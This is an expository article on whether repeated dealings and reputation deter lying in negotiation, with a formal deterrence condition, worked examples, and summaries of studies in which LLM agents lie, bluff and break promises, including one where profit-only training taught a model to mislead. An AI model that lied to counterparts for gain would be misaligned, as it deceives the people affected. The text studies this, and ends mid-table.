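# Repeated encounters and reputation as a deterrent to deception in multi-agent negotiation

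## What an agent can gain by lying in a single negotiation

In a negotiation, parties whose interests partly conflict look for an agreement that each prefers to walking away. The parties may be people, firms, states or computer programs that act for them. Economists and computer scientists study negotiation mostly through game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Work on multi-agent negotiation is about software negotiators, many of which are now LLM agents, programs that use a large language model to act for a user.

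Almost every negotiator has private information, meaning something relevant to the deal that the other party doesn't know. A contractor, for example, knows what a job will cost when the customer does not. The most important private information is usually the reservation price, the worst price a party would accept rather than walk away. If a seller would accept anything above 40 and a buyer would pay anything up to 100, every price in between leaves both better off, and they have a surplus of 60 to divide. Neither knows the other's limit, so each is tempted to lie about its own, because it does better if the other believes that limit is tighter than it is.

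Two agents that meet only once have little reason not to lie. If they expect to meet again, or if future partners will hear how they behaved, an agent may lose more later by lying than it gains now. Whether that prospect keeps a self-interested agent honest depends first on how much it can gain by lying in the current deal.

### One seller with two possible costs

In a simple example, a buyer values each job in a series at 100. The seller's cost for each job is independently either 40 or 60, with equal probability, and only the seller learns it. The seller states a cost, and the two trade at the price midway between the stated cost and 100.

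| True cost | Stated cost | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 20 |

An honest seller gains 30 when the job costs 40 and 20 when it costs 60, for an average of 25. When the cost is 60, the seller does best by telling the truth, because claiming 40 would lower the price and the buyer knows that no cost exceeds 60. When the cost is 40, claiming 60 raises the seller's gain from 30 to 40. The gain from a lie, written g, is what the liar earns in the present deal beyond what the truth would have earned, so here g = 10. The cost is 40 in half the jobs, so a seller who always claims 60 averages 30 a job instead of 25. The extra money comes entirely from the buyer, because the lie doesn't change what the job costs to do.

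Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium if no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. An honest seller and a trusting buyer are not an equilibrium of a single deal, since the seller can gain 10 by lying. The problem is worse when both sides have private limits. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* explains that buyers and sellers would jointly do best if everyone bid their true reservation value, but each has an incentive to shade the bid. Shading can prevent deals as well as shift the price. A buyer who would pay 70 but says 50 may never trade with a seller who would accept 60 but says 75. Bargainers who expect such claims may need to go through a costly dispute before either believes the other's stated limit.

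### Lies, bluffs, broken promises and omissions

Deception means causing a false belief on purpose, and lying is one way to do it. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by telling someone something the speaker believes is false, intending the listener to believe it. A statement can be a lie even if it is true or the listener doesn't believe it.

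A negotiator can lie about facts, its own limits, or what it will do. If a seller falsely claims that its materials cost 60, an invoice may contradict it. If it falsely says it would never accept less than 80, it is lying about its own limits, which no invoice records. A bluff is a lie about what the speaker will do, such as a seller's threat to walk out at 75 when it has no intention of leaving. The buyer can test the threat immediately by refusing to offer more. A broken promise is a lie only if the speaker never meant to keep it, but the other side usually notices the breach because it is waiting for the goods.

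The traditional definition of lying excludes omissions, because they involve no statement, and it also excludes misleading truths. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former partner that week. She answers truthfully that the former partner has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. Someone who later checks her answer will find that it was true. A deterrent that depends on detecting lies therefore works much better against some of these practices than others.

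American legal ethics rules draw roughly the same line. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. But as Todd notes in an ethics column for the District of Columbia Bar, the official comment on this rule says that estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are not ordinarily statements of material fact. Lawyers also generally have no duty to volunteer facts that hurt their client, according to course material from the University of Texas School of Law. Professional convention thus tolerates misstatements about the reservation price, which are the main way to gain by lying in simple haggling. Negotiators who know this convention also have reason not to take such statements too seriously.

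### When talk is cheap

The seller's stated cost is cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. Such talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, consider a firm that must put an applicant, Sally, in either a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. Suppose that an able Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and nothing from the other, while a less able Sally gets nothing from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. Either way she wants the firm to know the truth, so she tells it and the firm can believe her. If a less able Sally also got 2 from the demanding job, she would claim high ability too, and the firm would learn nothing from the claim.

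The seller is in the second situation. Whether the cost is 40 or 60, the seller wants the buyer to believe it is 60. A buyer who understands this and will never deal with the seller again should ignore the claim. The seller gains the g of 10 only if the buyer believes the claim, and in a one-off deal only a naive buyer would. In a series of deals, the buyer may have a better reason to believe it, because the seller has future business to lose.

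A listener can sometimes trust a speaker partially. If the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little, vague statements can stay credible even though precise ones cannot, because the next available exaggeration would go further than the speaker wants. There is also always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker gains nothing by being informative. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium absurd when the parties share a language and have no reason to mislead each other.

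They also concede that people lie less, and question each other less, than the theory implies they should. They cite a bargaining experiment in which people who knew only their own limits, and were allowed to talk, captured more of the possible gains than theory allows for purely self-interested bargainers. They interpret this to mean that some people tell the truth even when it is against their interest. The calculations of g therefore describe an agent without that scruple, which is the kind of agent a deterrent has to influence.

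A short general argument suggests that agreeing on a better rule than the midpoint would not help the parties much. The argument covers any rule that turns the two parties' stated preferences, together with what each gets if talks fail, into an outcome. It assumes that one party knows the other's true preferences, that the other reports honestly, and that nobody can check the first party's report. The first party can then compare the outcomes that the rule would produce between the honest party and each possible partner, and claim to be the partner who leads to the outcome it likes best. In the example, the buyer's loss is limited to 10 only because the buyer knows that the cost is 40 or 60. If the buyer thought any cost up to 100 possible, the seller could claim 98 and sell at 99.

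The argument shows that the liar can choose freely from the list, but not that lying always helps. If a coin toss lets one party decide everything, for instance, the liar's best choice is the outcome honesty would have produced. Rules of this kind seem to be the only ones under which lying never helps, and they give up most of what the parties could gain by trading concessions. The argument also rests on strong assumptions. When both sides' preferences are hidden, the liar has to guess which false claim will work, and it is unclear how far the liar can still exploit a given rule.

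### Hidden letters and phantom letters

Sometimes the structure of a deal makes lying unprofitable even if the agents will never meet again. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, showed this for two delivery agents. Each starts at a post office with letters, has to get them all delivered, and must then return. The agents can reduce their walking by swapping letters. An agent's gain is the distance it would have walked alone minus the distance it walks under the deal. Both agents first announce which letters they have, then bargain as if the announcements were true.

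The analysis assumes that agents can verify that a partner has delivered the letters it took on. It also assumes that a false announcement can be discovered only during the negotiation, in which case the penalty is unlimited, and that each negotiation stands alone, with no history. A lie is "safe" if it has no chance of being discovered.

In the first case, the post office is on a ring road 8 metres long. Agent B has a letter for a house on the far side, 4 metres away. Agent A has one letter for a house 1 metre from the post office and another for a house 3 metres away in the other direction. Working alone, each agent would walk 8 metres to deliver its letters and return. A single trip round the ring delivers everything, so if both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who makes it. Each then expects to walk 4 metres, a gain of 4 over working alone.

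Suppose A doesn't mention the nearer letter. A then appears to need only 6 metres on its own, so it would seem unreasonable for A to accept an 8-metre trip that includes B's address. B must go to the far side anyway and can pass A's announced address on the way home without walking any farther, so B takes that letter too. A delivers the hidden letter with a 2-metre round trip and gains 6 instead of 4, while B gains nothing. The lie is safe because B has no reason to ask about a letter that A never mentioned.

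An agent can also gain by inventing work. In the second case, A claims to have an extra letter for an address beyond the last place it really needs to visit. Since A supposedly has to go that way, the agents agree that A will make the deliveries along the route and B will do the rest. A turns back early and gains 4, instead of the 3 it would gain by being honest. B cannot tell whether A delivered the extra letter, because that letter was supposedly A's own responsibility.

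Both lies fail if the agents can bargain over the odds of a lottery in which one of them does all the work. If A hides the nearer letter, A appears to have less to save by cooperating, and an equal split of the apparent savings gives A the full round with probability 3/8. But whenever B does the round, A still has to make a secret 2-metre trip. A's expected walk is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4¼ metres, so A gains 3¾ metres, less than the 4 A would gain by being honest. Inventing a phantom letter is worse, because the lottery may assign it to B, who will ask A to hand it over. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that if the agents always settle on such an all-or-nothing lottery, no lie is both safe and profitable.

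This result depends on the penalty being unlimited and on letters being objects that an agent may have to produce. If the fine were modest, A might well risk claiming the phantom letter. *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (1991), by the same two researchers, again finds profitable lies, this time in a toy world of stacked blocks where agents' goals can conflict outright. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's later *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* separates an agent's goal from its worth, meaning how much the agent values reaching the goal. Two cars at a junction can tell each other's goals from their lanes, but how much each values going first is much harder to infer. A reservation price is also hard to infer, and nobody can ask to inspect it as they could a letter.

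### What lying earns AI negotiators

LLM agents bargain in ordinary language, so they can use every form of deception. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) set thirteen models against one another in business-school negotiation exercises of up to six rounds, with private payoffs on both sides. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini-high from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, Grok 3, Grok 3 Mini, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, and ERNIE 4.5 from Baidu. Newer versions have since replaced most of them. GPT-5 also judged whether negotiators lied. It compared each transcript with both sides' private instructions and counted a lie when a negotiator stated as fact something that the instructions contradicted, or invented a fact such as a boss's refusal. It did not count omissions or vague remarks about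 a tight budget, so the figures exclude much deception in the wider sense.

Without added planning aids, Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32, compared with 11 for Grok 4. Twelve of the thirteen models lied more when haggling over a single price than when negotiating several issues. The rate for o4-mini-high rose from 6 lies per 100 messages in talks with several issues to 47 in price haggling. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, and its rate fell from 48 to 24. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price haggling relies on claims about costs, urgency and rival quotes that the other side cannot check.

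In 3,270 multi-issue deals that left both sides better off, the side that lied more tended to take more of the surplus. A one-standard-deviation difference in lie rates was associated with an extra 1.86 percentage points of the surplus, while a one-standard-deviation advantage in perceived reputation was associated with 1.77 points less. Perceived reputation here is a rating by another judge model, GPT-5.2, of how suitable each negotiator looked for repeat business, based on the same transcript. No later partner saw the rating or acted on it.

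These associations do not prove that lying caused the larger share, because agents were not randomly assigned to lie or tell the truth. The statistical model accounts for stable differences between the language models, but an agent that happened to bargain hard in a particular conversation may have both lied more and won more. The sample also excludes talks that collapsed, so the results omit the losses from lies that wrecked a deal. The association is also small. Across all the exercises, GPT-5 won the largest average share, 58%, with a middling 23 lies per 100 messages.

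A second study casts further doubt on whether untrained models profit much from misleading each other. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B each played both buyer and seller. In some conditions, one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own and a likely range. A judge model rated the informed side's honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), which means the informed side made mostly misleading claims and told few outright lies.

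Yet the informed side got the smaller share of the surplus every time. Informed sellers took between 28% and 42%, and informed buyers between 32% and 37%. The uninformed agents opened with aggressive offers, usually beyond what the other side could accept, while the informed agents opened with mild offers and made concessions. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the written messages and left only the numbers, uninformed GPT-5.2 buyers lost about half of their advantage, so informed sellers did better without messages. The study did not test informed agents that were made to be honest, so g cannot be estimated from it. It does show that an agent can be willing to mislead without having the skill to profit from it.

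Newer models' lies have not been counted in this way, but *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in single deals under different disclosure rules. Some misleading claims failed. GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share from 27% to 93%, and its counterpart objected and got a fairer deal. The experiments also show why an agent might hide its limit only to protect itself. When both sides knew each other's limits and had six messages to exchange, Grok 4.7 sellers who spoke first took 98.7% of the surplus. Claude Opus 5.5 agents with the same information split it almost evenly, so how much an agent loses by revealing its limit depends heavily on its counterpart.

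Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own share of the surplus and not for deception. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the surplus and cut its honesty score by 0.35. Training it as a seller moved the price in its favour by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method, and cut its honesty score by as much as 0.72. In one version, the trained seller's average price exceeded the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money on average by making a deal.

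The trained buyer apparently made most of this profit through its messages, since its price advantage almost disappeared without them. The trained seller kept its advantage without messages but closed very few deals, which suggests that it relied more on hard offers than on clever lies. The evidence comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, but it is still the clearest sign so far that an agent that learns only from profit can learn to mislead. The training gave the agent no reason to do otherwise. Every game was a single encounter, and the agents carried no memory between negotiations.

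## How future meetings change the value of a lie

The seller in the earlier example gained 10 by claiming that a job costing 40 would cost 60. If the same buyer will have more jobs to give out, with no fixed end to the series, the lie still earns 10 today, but it also puts future work at risk. The buyer may later learn what the job really cost, perhaps from a subcontractor, and hire someone else. The lie is profitable overall only if the 10 exceeds the future profit the seller can expect to lose.

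### The condition for honesty

The comparison needs four quantities besides g. The weight of the future, δ, is how much one unit earned in the next deal is worth now, so if δ is 0.9, earning 10 in the next deal is worth 9 today. The detection probability, q, is the chance that the other party later discovers a given lie. The value of being trusted, v, is the average gain per deal of an agent whose word others accept. The fallback, p, is the agent's average gain per deal after one of its lies has been discovered.

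An exposed liar loses v − p in every later deal. Valued today, the loss in the next deal is δ(v − p), the loss in the deal after that is δ²(v − p), and so on. The series δ + δ² + δ³ + … adds up to δ/(1 − δ), so exposure costs δ(v − p)/(1 − δ) in total. The liar pays this only with probability q. A self-interested agent therefore has no reason to lie if

g ≤ qδ(v − p)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives the lowest weight of the future that keeps the agent honest:

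δ ≥ g / (g + q(v − p)).

In the example, g is 10 and v is 25, an honest seller's average per job. If the buyer never deals with an exposed liar again, p is 0. The threshold is then 10/(10 + 25), or 0.29, if every lie is exposed, and 10/(10 + 5), or 0.67, if only one in five is.

The same condition can be stated as a number of deals. For an agent that values later money as highly as present money, δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of further deals. The agent stays honest if that number is at least g divided by q(v − p).

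| Deal | Share of lies found out | Threshold for δ | Further deals needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual size (g = 10) | All | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Usual size (g = 10) | One in five | 0.67 | 2 |
| Ten times the usual size (g = 100) | All | 0.80 | 4 |
| Ten times the usual size (g = 100) | One in five | 0.95 | 20 |

The derivation compares telling one lie with staying honest from then on, but a seller might instead plan to lie on every cheap job until the buyer catches it, averaging 30 a job until then. The thresholds for this plan are exactly the same, because in repeated games of this kind, if no single departure from a strategy is profitable at any point, a longer plan of departures is not profitable either.

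Deterrence depends heavily on p being 0. A milder buyer might keep dealing with the exposed seller but ignore its claims and pay a flat 75 for every job. The seller would then gain 35 on cheap jobs and 15 on expensive ones, an average of 25, which is the same as it earned by being honest. Because v − p would be zero, the lie would not be deterred however much the seller valued future earnings.

### What goes into the weight of the future

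δ combines patience with the chance that there is a next deal, and the two multiply. A supplier that values money from the next order at 98% of money today, and thinks the customer has a 75% chance of coming back, has a δ of about 0.74. That is enough to keep it honest even if only one lie in five comes out. If the chance of a return falls to 60%, δ drops to 0.59 and the supplier does better by lying.

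Long gaps between deals also lower δ. A builder may work for a household once in fifteen years. At 5% interest, money that far off is worth about 48% of its face value, and if the household has an even chance of hiring the same builder again, δ is 0.24. With the example's numbers, the builder gains by lying even if the household is certain to find out, and only word of mouth to other customers could change that.

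The relevant δ is the one assumed by whoever decides what to say. A salesperson who leaves next month may give almost no weight to the firm's future customers, although the firm expects to deal with them for decades. Conversely, an agent that overestimates its chances of repeat business may stay honest with a customer who was never coming back.

### One unusually large deal

Suppose one job is ten times the usual size, and the seller can gain 100 by lying about its cost. Later jobs are ordinary, so exposure still costs the seller 25 a job. The threshold rises from 0.29 to 100/(100 + 25), or 0.80. A seller with a δ of 0.7 would tell the truth about every ordinary job and lie about the big one.

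A long run of honesty in small deals is therefore weak evidence of honesty in a large one, because the seller could lie in the large deal without any change in motives. The incentive to lie depends on the size of the deal relative to those that follow. If every job grew tenfold, g, v and p would all grow by the same factor and the threshold would return to 0.29.

The parties can lower the threshold by splitting a large job into stages and settling the price of each stage separately. Each lie then earns less and puts the remaining stages at risk. This works only if the buyer can learn the true cost of one stage before pricing the next. If the buyer learns the costs only at the end, the seller can lie at every stage, and splitting the job deters lying no more than a single deal would.

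### Why honesty is possible but not assured

When δ is above the threshold, honesty by the seller and trust by the buyer can be an equilibrium in a series of deals, although they were not one in a single deal. The seller reports its true cost and the buyer believes it until a lie comes to light, after which the two stop dealing.

This is one case of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Roughly, if the parties care enough about the future and can see each other's past actions, almost any pattern of conduct can be an equilibrium. The pattern only has to give each party more, on average, than the others could hold it down to.

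"Almost any pattern" includes many that nobody would call honest. The seller might claim 60 every time while the buyer ignores every claim and pays a flat price, which is an equilibrium however large δ is. Or the buyer might pay 80 for every job, cheap or not, because it expects the seller to refuse anything less and a gain of 20 is better than none.

So a high δ can sustain honesty but doesn't guarantee it. A seller who joins a market where no buyer believes anybody earns nothing extra by telling the truth, since buyers treat honest and dishonest sellers alike. For that seller v and p are equal, so it has no reason to be honest in the first deal even if it expects a thousand more. The theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium a given pair will settle into. That depends on what each expects of the other, which may come from custom, from talk beforehand or from how the first few deals happened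 to go.

### When both parties know which deal is the last

The prospect of future business may not deter lying when both parties know which job will be the last. Suppose they both know that the buyer has exactly twenty jobs to give out. In the twentieth, the seller has no later business to protect, so it claims 60 whatever its true cost, and the buyer, expecting this, ignores the claim. A good name is therefore worth nothing in the twentieth job, so the seller has no reason to protect it in the nineteenth. It lies in that job too, and the buyer ignores that claim as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier job, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

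The threat of losing later jobs fails because the buyer's later distrust does not depend on what the seller does now. Enough money is at stake, since before the first job the seller has nineteen later jobs worth 25 each, or 475 in all, against a gain of 10 from lying.

The same logic applies to games in which two players negotiate a swap of resources and then each decides whether to send what it promised. If the number of meetings is finite, the players make no swaps in equilibrium, however much both would gain from them.

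Few real trading relationships collapse like this. The argument's first premise is that both parties know when the series ends, and each knows that the other knows. Knowing an upper limit is enough. If the parties are sure there cannot be more than a hundred jobs, the reasoning can start at the hundredth, even though they will probably stop long before it.

Both must also care only about their own gains. But Farrell and Rabin concede that some people tell the truth even against their own interest. Such a seller reports honestly even in the last job, and a buyer who knows this has a reason to listen.

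The parties must also reason backward from the last job to the first, and expect each other to do so. In the last job, the seller only needs to know its own interest. In the nineteenth, it must also predict that the buyer will ignore its claim in the twentieth. Each earlier job adds another layer of beliefs about the other's beliefs, so the chain of reasoning is very long by the first of the twenty jobs. If the buyer thinks there is even a small chance that the seller is honest by nature, this reasoning can fail, and a selfish seller may then benefit from acting honestly until near the end to build a reputation.

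Finally, the single deal must have only one equilibrium, so that behavior in the last deal cannot depend on what happened earlier. Benoit and Krishna (1985) dropped this premise in *Finitely Repeated Games*. They proved that if each player has both better and worse equilibria in the single game, a long enough series with a fixed end can, under mild conditions, support nearly every outcome that an endless series can.

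Suppose that each of the twenty jobs goes ahead only if both parties prepare for it, at a small cost, without knowing whether the other has done so. The last job then has two equilibria. In one, both parties prepare and trade at a flat 75, for an average gain of about 25 each. In the other, neither prepares because each expects the other not to, and both get nothing. The parties can choose between the two based on the seller's record. A seller who lies in the nineteenth job gains 10 but loses 25 in the twentieth if the buyer finds out in time. The seller therefore does better to be honest in the nineteenth job and in every job before it. The buyer has to ignore what the seller says only in the last job.

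If only one lie in five is discovered, the seller would lie in the nineteenth job because the expected loss is only 5. With two jobs to come, the expected loss is 10, which equals the gain, so the seller's claims are credible up to the eighteenth job. The arrangement is weak because the buyer also loses 25 by staying away, and the two may be tempted to forget the lie and trade.

### When the end is uncertain

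A series can also end at random. Suppose that after every job there is a 95% chance of another. The series again lasts twenty jobs on average, but neither party can tell in advance which job will be the last, so backward induction cannot start. After the fortieth job, the seller can expect as many more jobs as it could after the first. If it is fully patient, its δ is 0.95, far above the 0.67 it needs when one lie in five is discovered.

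An uncertain end date keeps a seller honest only if the chance of another deal stays high. Two firms may not know when a contract will wind down, but both may know that after some date the chance of another order will stay too low to support honesty. The seller will then lie after that date and the buyer will expect it, so both can reason backwards from that date just as from the twentieth job. A negotiator who wants a counterpart to stay honest therefore has reason not to announce that the relationship is nearing its end, and to leave open the possibility of more business even when it doubts that any will come.

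### Experiments with fixed and random endings

Most experiments on this question use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other player does, each earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) compared matches that ended at random with matches of known length. In some sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether the pair would play again. The chance of continuing was zero, one half or three quarters, so matches lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In other sessions, the players knew they would play exactly one, two or four rounds.

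Players cooperated more when matches ended at random than when they had a known number of rounds, even though the expected length was the same. After some practice, about 46% cooperated in the first round when the chance of continuing was three quarters, compared with about 35% when they knew there would be four rounds. When the expected length was two rounds, the figures were about 31% and 13%. In the fixed four-round matches, cooperation fell steadily to about 11% in the last round, close to the rate among people who played only once.

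Dal Bó used two versions of the game. In one, the gain from defecting was large enough that cooperation could be an equilibrium only if δ was at least 0.54. In the other, the threshold was 0.45. When there was an even chance of another round (δ = 0.5), players cooperated more in the version with the lower threshold. So they responded to roughly the comparison in the deterrence condition, not only to a vague sense that the game would continue.

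However, not all players cooperated when cooperation could be an equilibrium. A 2018 review of such experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation is more common under those conditions, but becomes the usual choice only where it remains attractive to a player who is quite unsure what the other will do. The folk theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium but doesn't establish that players will choose it, so barely passing the threshold may not be enough to make cooperation usual.

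When players know which round is the last, they tend to cooperate for longer than backward induction predicts. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reanalysed earlier experiments in 2018 and ran a new one. Players tended to cooperate until some round near the end and then defect. The first defection came earlier as they gained experience, so cooperation did unravel, but slowly and only partly. In 2017 Mao and colleagues had 94 people play ten-round games on twenty consecutive weekdays, as many as 400 games each. First defections came earlier in the game for about a week and then stopped shifting. Around 40% of the players went on cooperating until a partner defected or the last round arrived, even though this cost them money. A minority who play this way may be enough to keep the others cooperating for most of each game.

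All of these experiments measure cooperation, not lying. The players have no private information, make no claims, and see exactly what the other did, so a defection resembles a lie that the victim always discovers at once. Croson, Boles and Murnighan, in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, examined how often bargainers deceive each other over several encounters and what follows when they do. In ultimatum bargaining, one side makes an offer, and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. The deceptions they list include misstated limits, bluffs and plainly false statements. The prisoner's dilemma allows none of these, so the percentages above show how people weigh the future but are a poor guide to how often they would lie.

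### Early models of programs that meet again

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's delivery agents negotiated once and kept no history. Other researchers in artificial intelligence soon dropped that assumption. *Beliefs, time and incomplete information in multiple encounter negotiations among autonomous agents* (Kraus, 1997) models programs that bargain over resources, know only part of what matters about each other and may meet more than once. Each program tries to maximise its own expected gain, and delays in bargaining can change what a resource is worth to each of them.

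An agent in this model relies heavily on its beliefs about what its opponent wants and what the opponent believes about it. In a single negotiation, a false belief matters only until the deal is done. If the agents may meet again, each has to consider what the present talks will lead the other to believe next time. The model includes strategies for a range of such situations. Kraus wanted them to be simple, to produce efficient agreements without delay, and to be stable, which in negotiation research usually means that no agent gains by being the only one to change its strategy.

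Work focused on lying in the same kind of setting covered when a lie is worth telling, how much the liar can gain, whether a system of negotiators still functions with a liar among them, and how a designer could discourage lies. The deterrence condition answers the first question in its simplest form, but it takes q, v and p as given, whereas agents that keep learning about each other would revise all three.

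A related problem arises when one program hires another. Kraus's *An overview of incentive contracting* considers self-interested agents that promise rewards to get others to do tasks for them, including in repeated encounters. A contractor may misstate what it can do, or take on the job and do it badly. In either case, the hiring agent can withhold later contracts.

### Ten rounds of promises between LLM agents

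None of the experiments with LLM negotiators described earlier let agents meet again. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did, although its agents played simple games and did not haggle. Groups of five agents played the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced to the others what it would do, and then chose an action. Announcements were not binding and did not directly affect payoffs. After the round, every agent saw what the others had announced and done, and gave each of them a trust score from 1 to 5. These scores appeared in the agents' instructions for the next round.

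The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, none of which is now the newest in its line. They played six games. In the diner's dilemma, five agents each order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally. In the public goods game, each agent decides how many of five tokens to put into a pool that grows by half and pays out equally to everyone. In the tragedy of the commons, the agents fish a lake whose stock collapses if they take too much. In the volunteer's dilemma, all the agents lose unless one forgoes a small gain. In the El Farol bar game, the bar is fun only if fewer than half of the agents go. In the weakest link game, everybody's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

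The share of announcements that agents broke varied widely. The percentages for single-model groups in the first and tenth rounds were as follows.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 90 → 92 | 100 → 21 | 96 → 98 |
| Public goods | 97 → 5 | 100 → 8 | 89 → 90 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 86 → 71 | 95 → 41 | 31 → 7 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 10 → 33 | 60 → 58 | 98 → 70 |
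| El Farol bar | 46 → 43 | 39 → 27 | 100 → 99 |
| Weakest link | 57 → 11 | 0 → 0 | 72 → 10 |

The diner's dilemma can be checked against the deterrence condition. If everybody orders the cheap dish, each agent earns 3.00. One agent that orders the expensive dish instead earns 6.80, so g is 3.80. If the others then order expensive dishes for good, each agent earns 2.00 a round, so v − p is 1.00. Everyone sees the orders, so q is 1. The threshold is 3.80/4.80, or 0.79, so an agent needs to expect about four more rounds for keeping its promise to be the better choice.

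GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones almost every time, and earned 2.00 throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 agents all broke their announcements in the first round, but only 6% did so in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. The rate fell because the agents mostly stopped announcing cheap dishes while still ordering expensive ones. Their earnings barely moved from 2.00, and the fall does not show that future meetings deterred them. Llama 4 Maverick agents almost always announced expensive dishes and then ordered cheap ones, and earned 2.99.

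Agents in the public goods game also became honest without always becoming cooperative. GPT-5.2 agents learned to announce truthfully that they would contribute next to nothing, and their earnings ended at 5.03, almost exactly what an agent gets when nobody contributes. Claude Opus 4.6 agents became both honest and more generous, and their earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which corresponds to contributions of about two tokens each. This result is the study's strongest support for the idea that repeated play leads agents to an honest and profitable arrangement.

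Claude Opus 4.6 agents kept every promise in the weakest link game, where an agent that promises full effort and gives less usually hurts itself. The gain from lying, g, is zero or negative in this game, so we can't learn anything about deterrence from the result. In the volunteer's dilemma, Shi and colleagues identify GPT-5.2 as the only model that broke its announcements more often over time. But Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell sharply after the first round, then rose from 41% in the second to 70% in the last.

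A broken promise is a lie only if the speaker never meant to keep it, so the private plans help to distinguish lies from changes of mind. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick had already written plans to break more than 96% of the promises they broke. For GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, the figure was 4.5%, so the increase there was mostly in changes of mind. The plans are also text that the models generated, and may not reflect what actually produced the choice.

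The instructions limit what the experiment can show about the prospect of future meetings. As printed, they did not give the number of rounds or mention that payoffs from later rounds would count. Each agent's instruction was to "maximize your outcome". From the second round on, each agent saw its own earlier assessments of the others, so it could tell that the game had been repeated, but it had to guess whether the game would continue. The agents' δ is therefore unknown and may have been close to zero. This would also explain why there was no general rush of broken promises in the tenth round, which the agents could not recognise as the last.

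The experiment measures how agents adjust after seeing promises broken, and some hardly adjusted. When one Llama 4 Maverick agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents in the diner's dilemma and announced first, it earned 0.82 a round while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it earned 0.02 against their 2.62. It tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds. It did even worse when it spoke last and could see everyone else's announcements. The pattern is not universal, since two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents did better than the GPT-5.2 agents. But where it held, the other agents had no reason to keep their word, because breaking it brought no later penalty.

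Keeping promises and cooperating also need separate tests. Shi and colleagues mention a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues in which repetition led LLM agents to cooperate, though less so when their partners kept changing. The benchmark measured whether agents kept cooperating, not whether they kept their word. In all six promise games, each agent received a full report of what the others had done as soon as the round ended, but a buyer who wants to know whether a job really cost 60 gets no such report.

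## Whether the lie is found out

A buyer who has paid 80 for a job that cost the seller 40 sees only a finished job. The lie stays hidden unless a subcontractor talks or an invoice turns up. The detection probability, q, depends mostly on what the lie was about.

A broken promise is usually the easiest to catch. Buyers usually discover a false claim about goods by using them, though this may take years if the claim was about how long a pump will last. A lie about a seller's costs is harder to detect because the evidence is in the seller's own books. A lie about the seller's limit, the lowest price it can accept, is harder still to expose. A seller who says it can't go below 80, then takes 70 from someone else a month later, can always say that its circumstances have changed. In a laboratory, the experimenter can reveal both sides' limits between rounds, but nobody does this for real negotiators.

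Arguments that repetition keeps people honest often assume that lies are found out. A familiar threat is to ignore an adviser for good after one lie. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, note that this can be an equilibrium if the truth eventually comes out, but they doubt that the parties would carry out a punishment that hurts them both. Their own model lets each party see the other's whole strategy after every round, which they concede is unlikely in practice. They argue that their results would still hold if the parties saw only the true situation, the message and the action taken, though most buyers don't see even that much.

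In the running example, a lie gains the seller 10, and exposure costs it 25 in every later job. The deterrence condition then gives these thresholds:

| Detection probability (q) | Threshold for δ | Further deals needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
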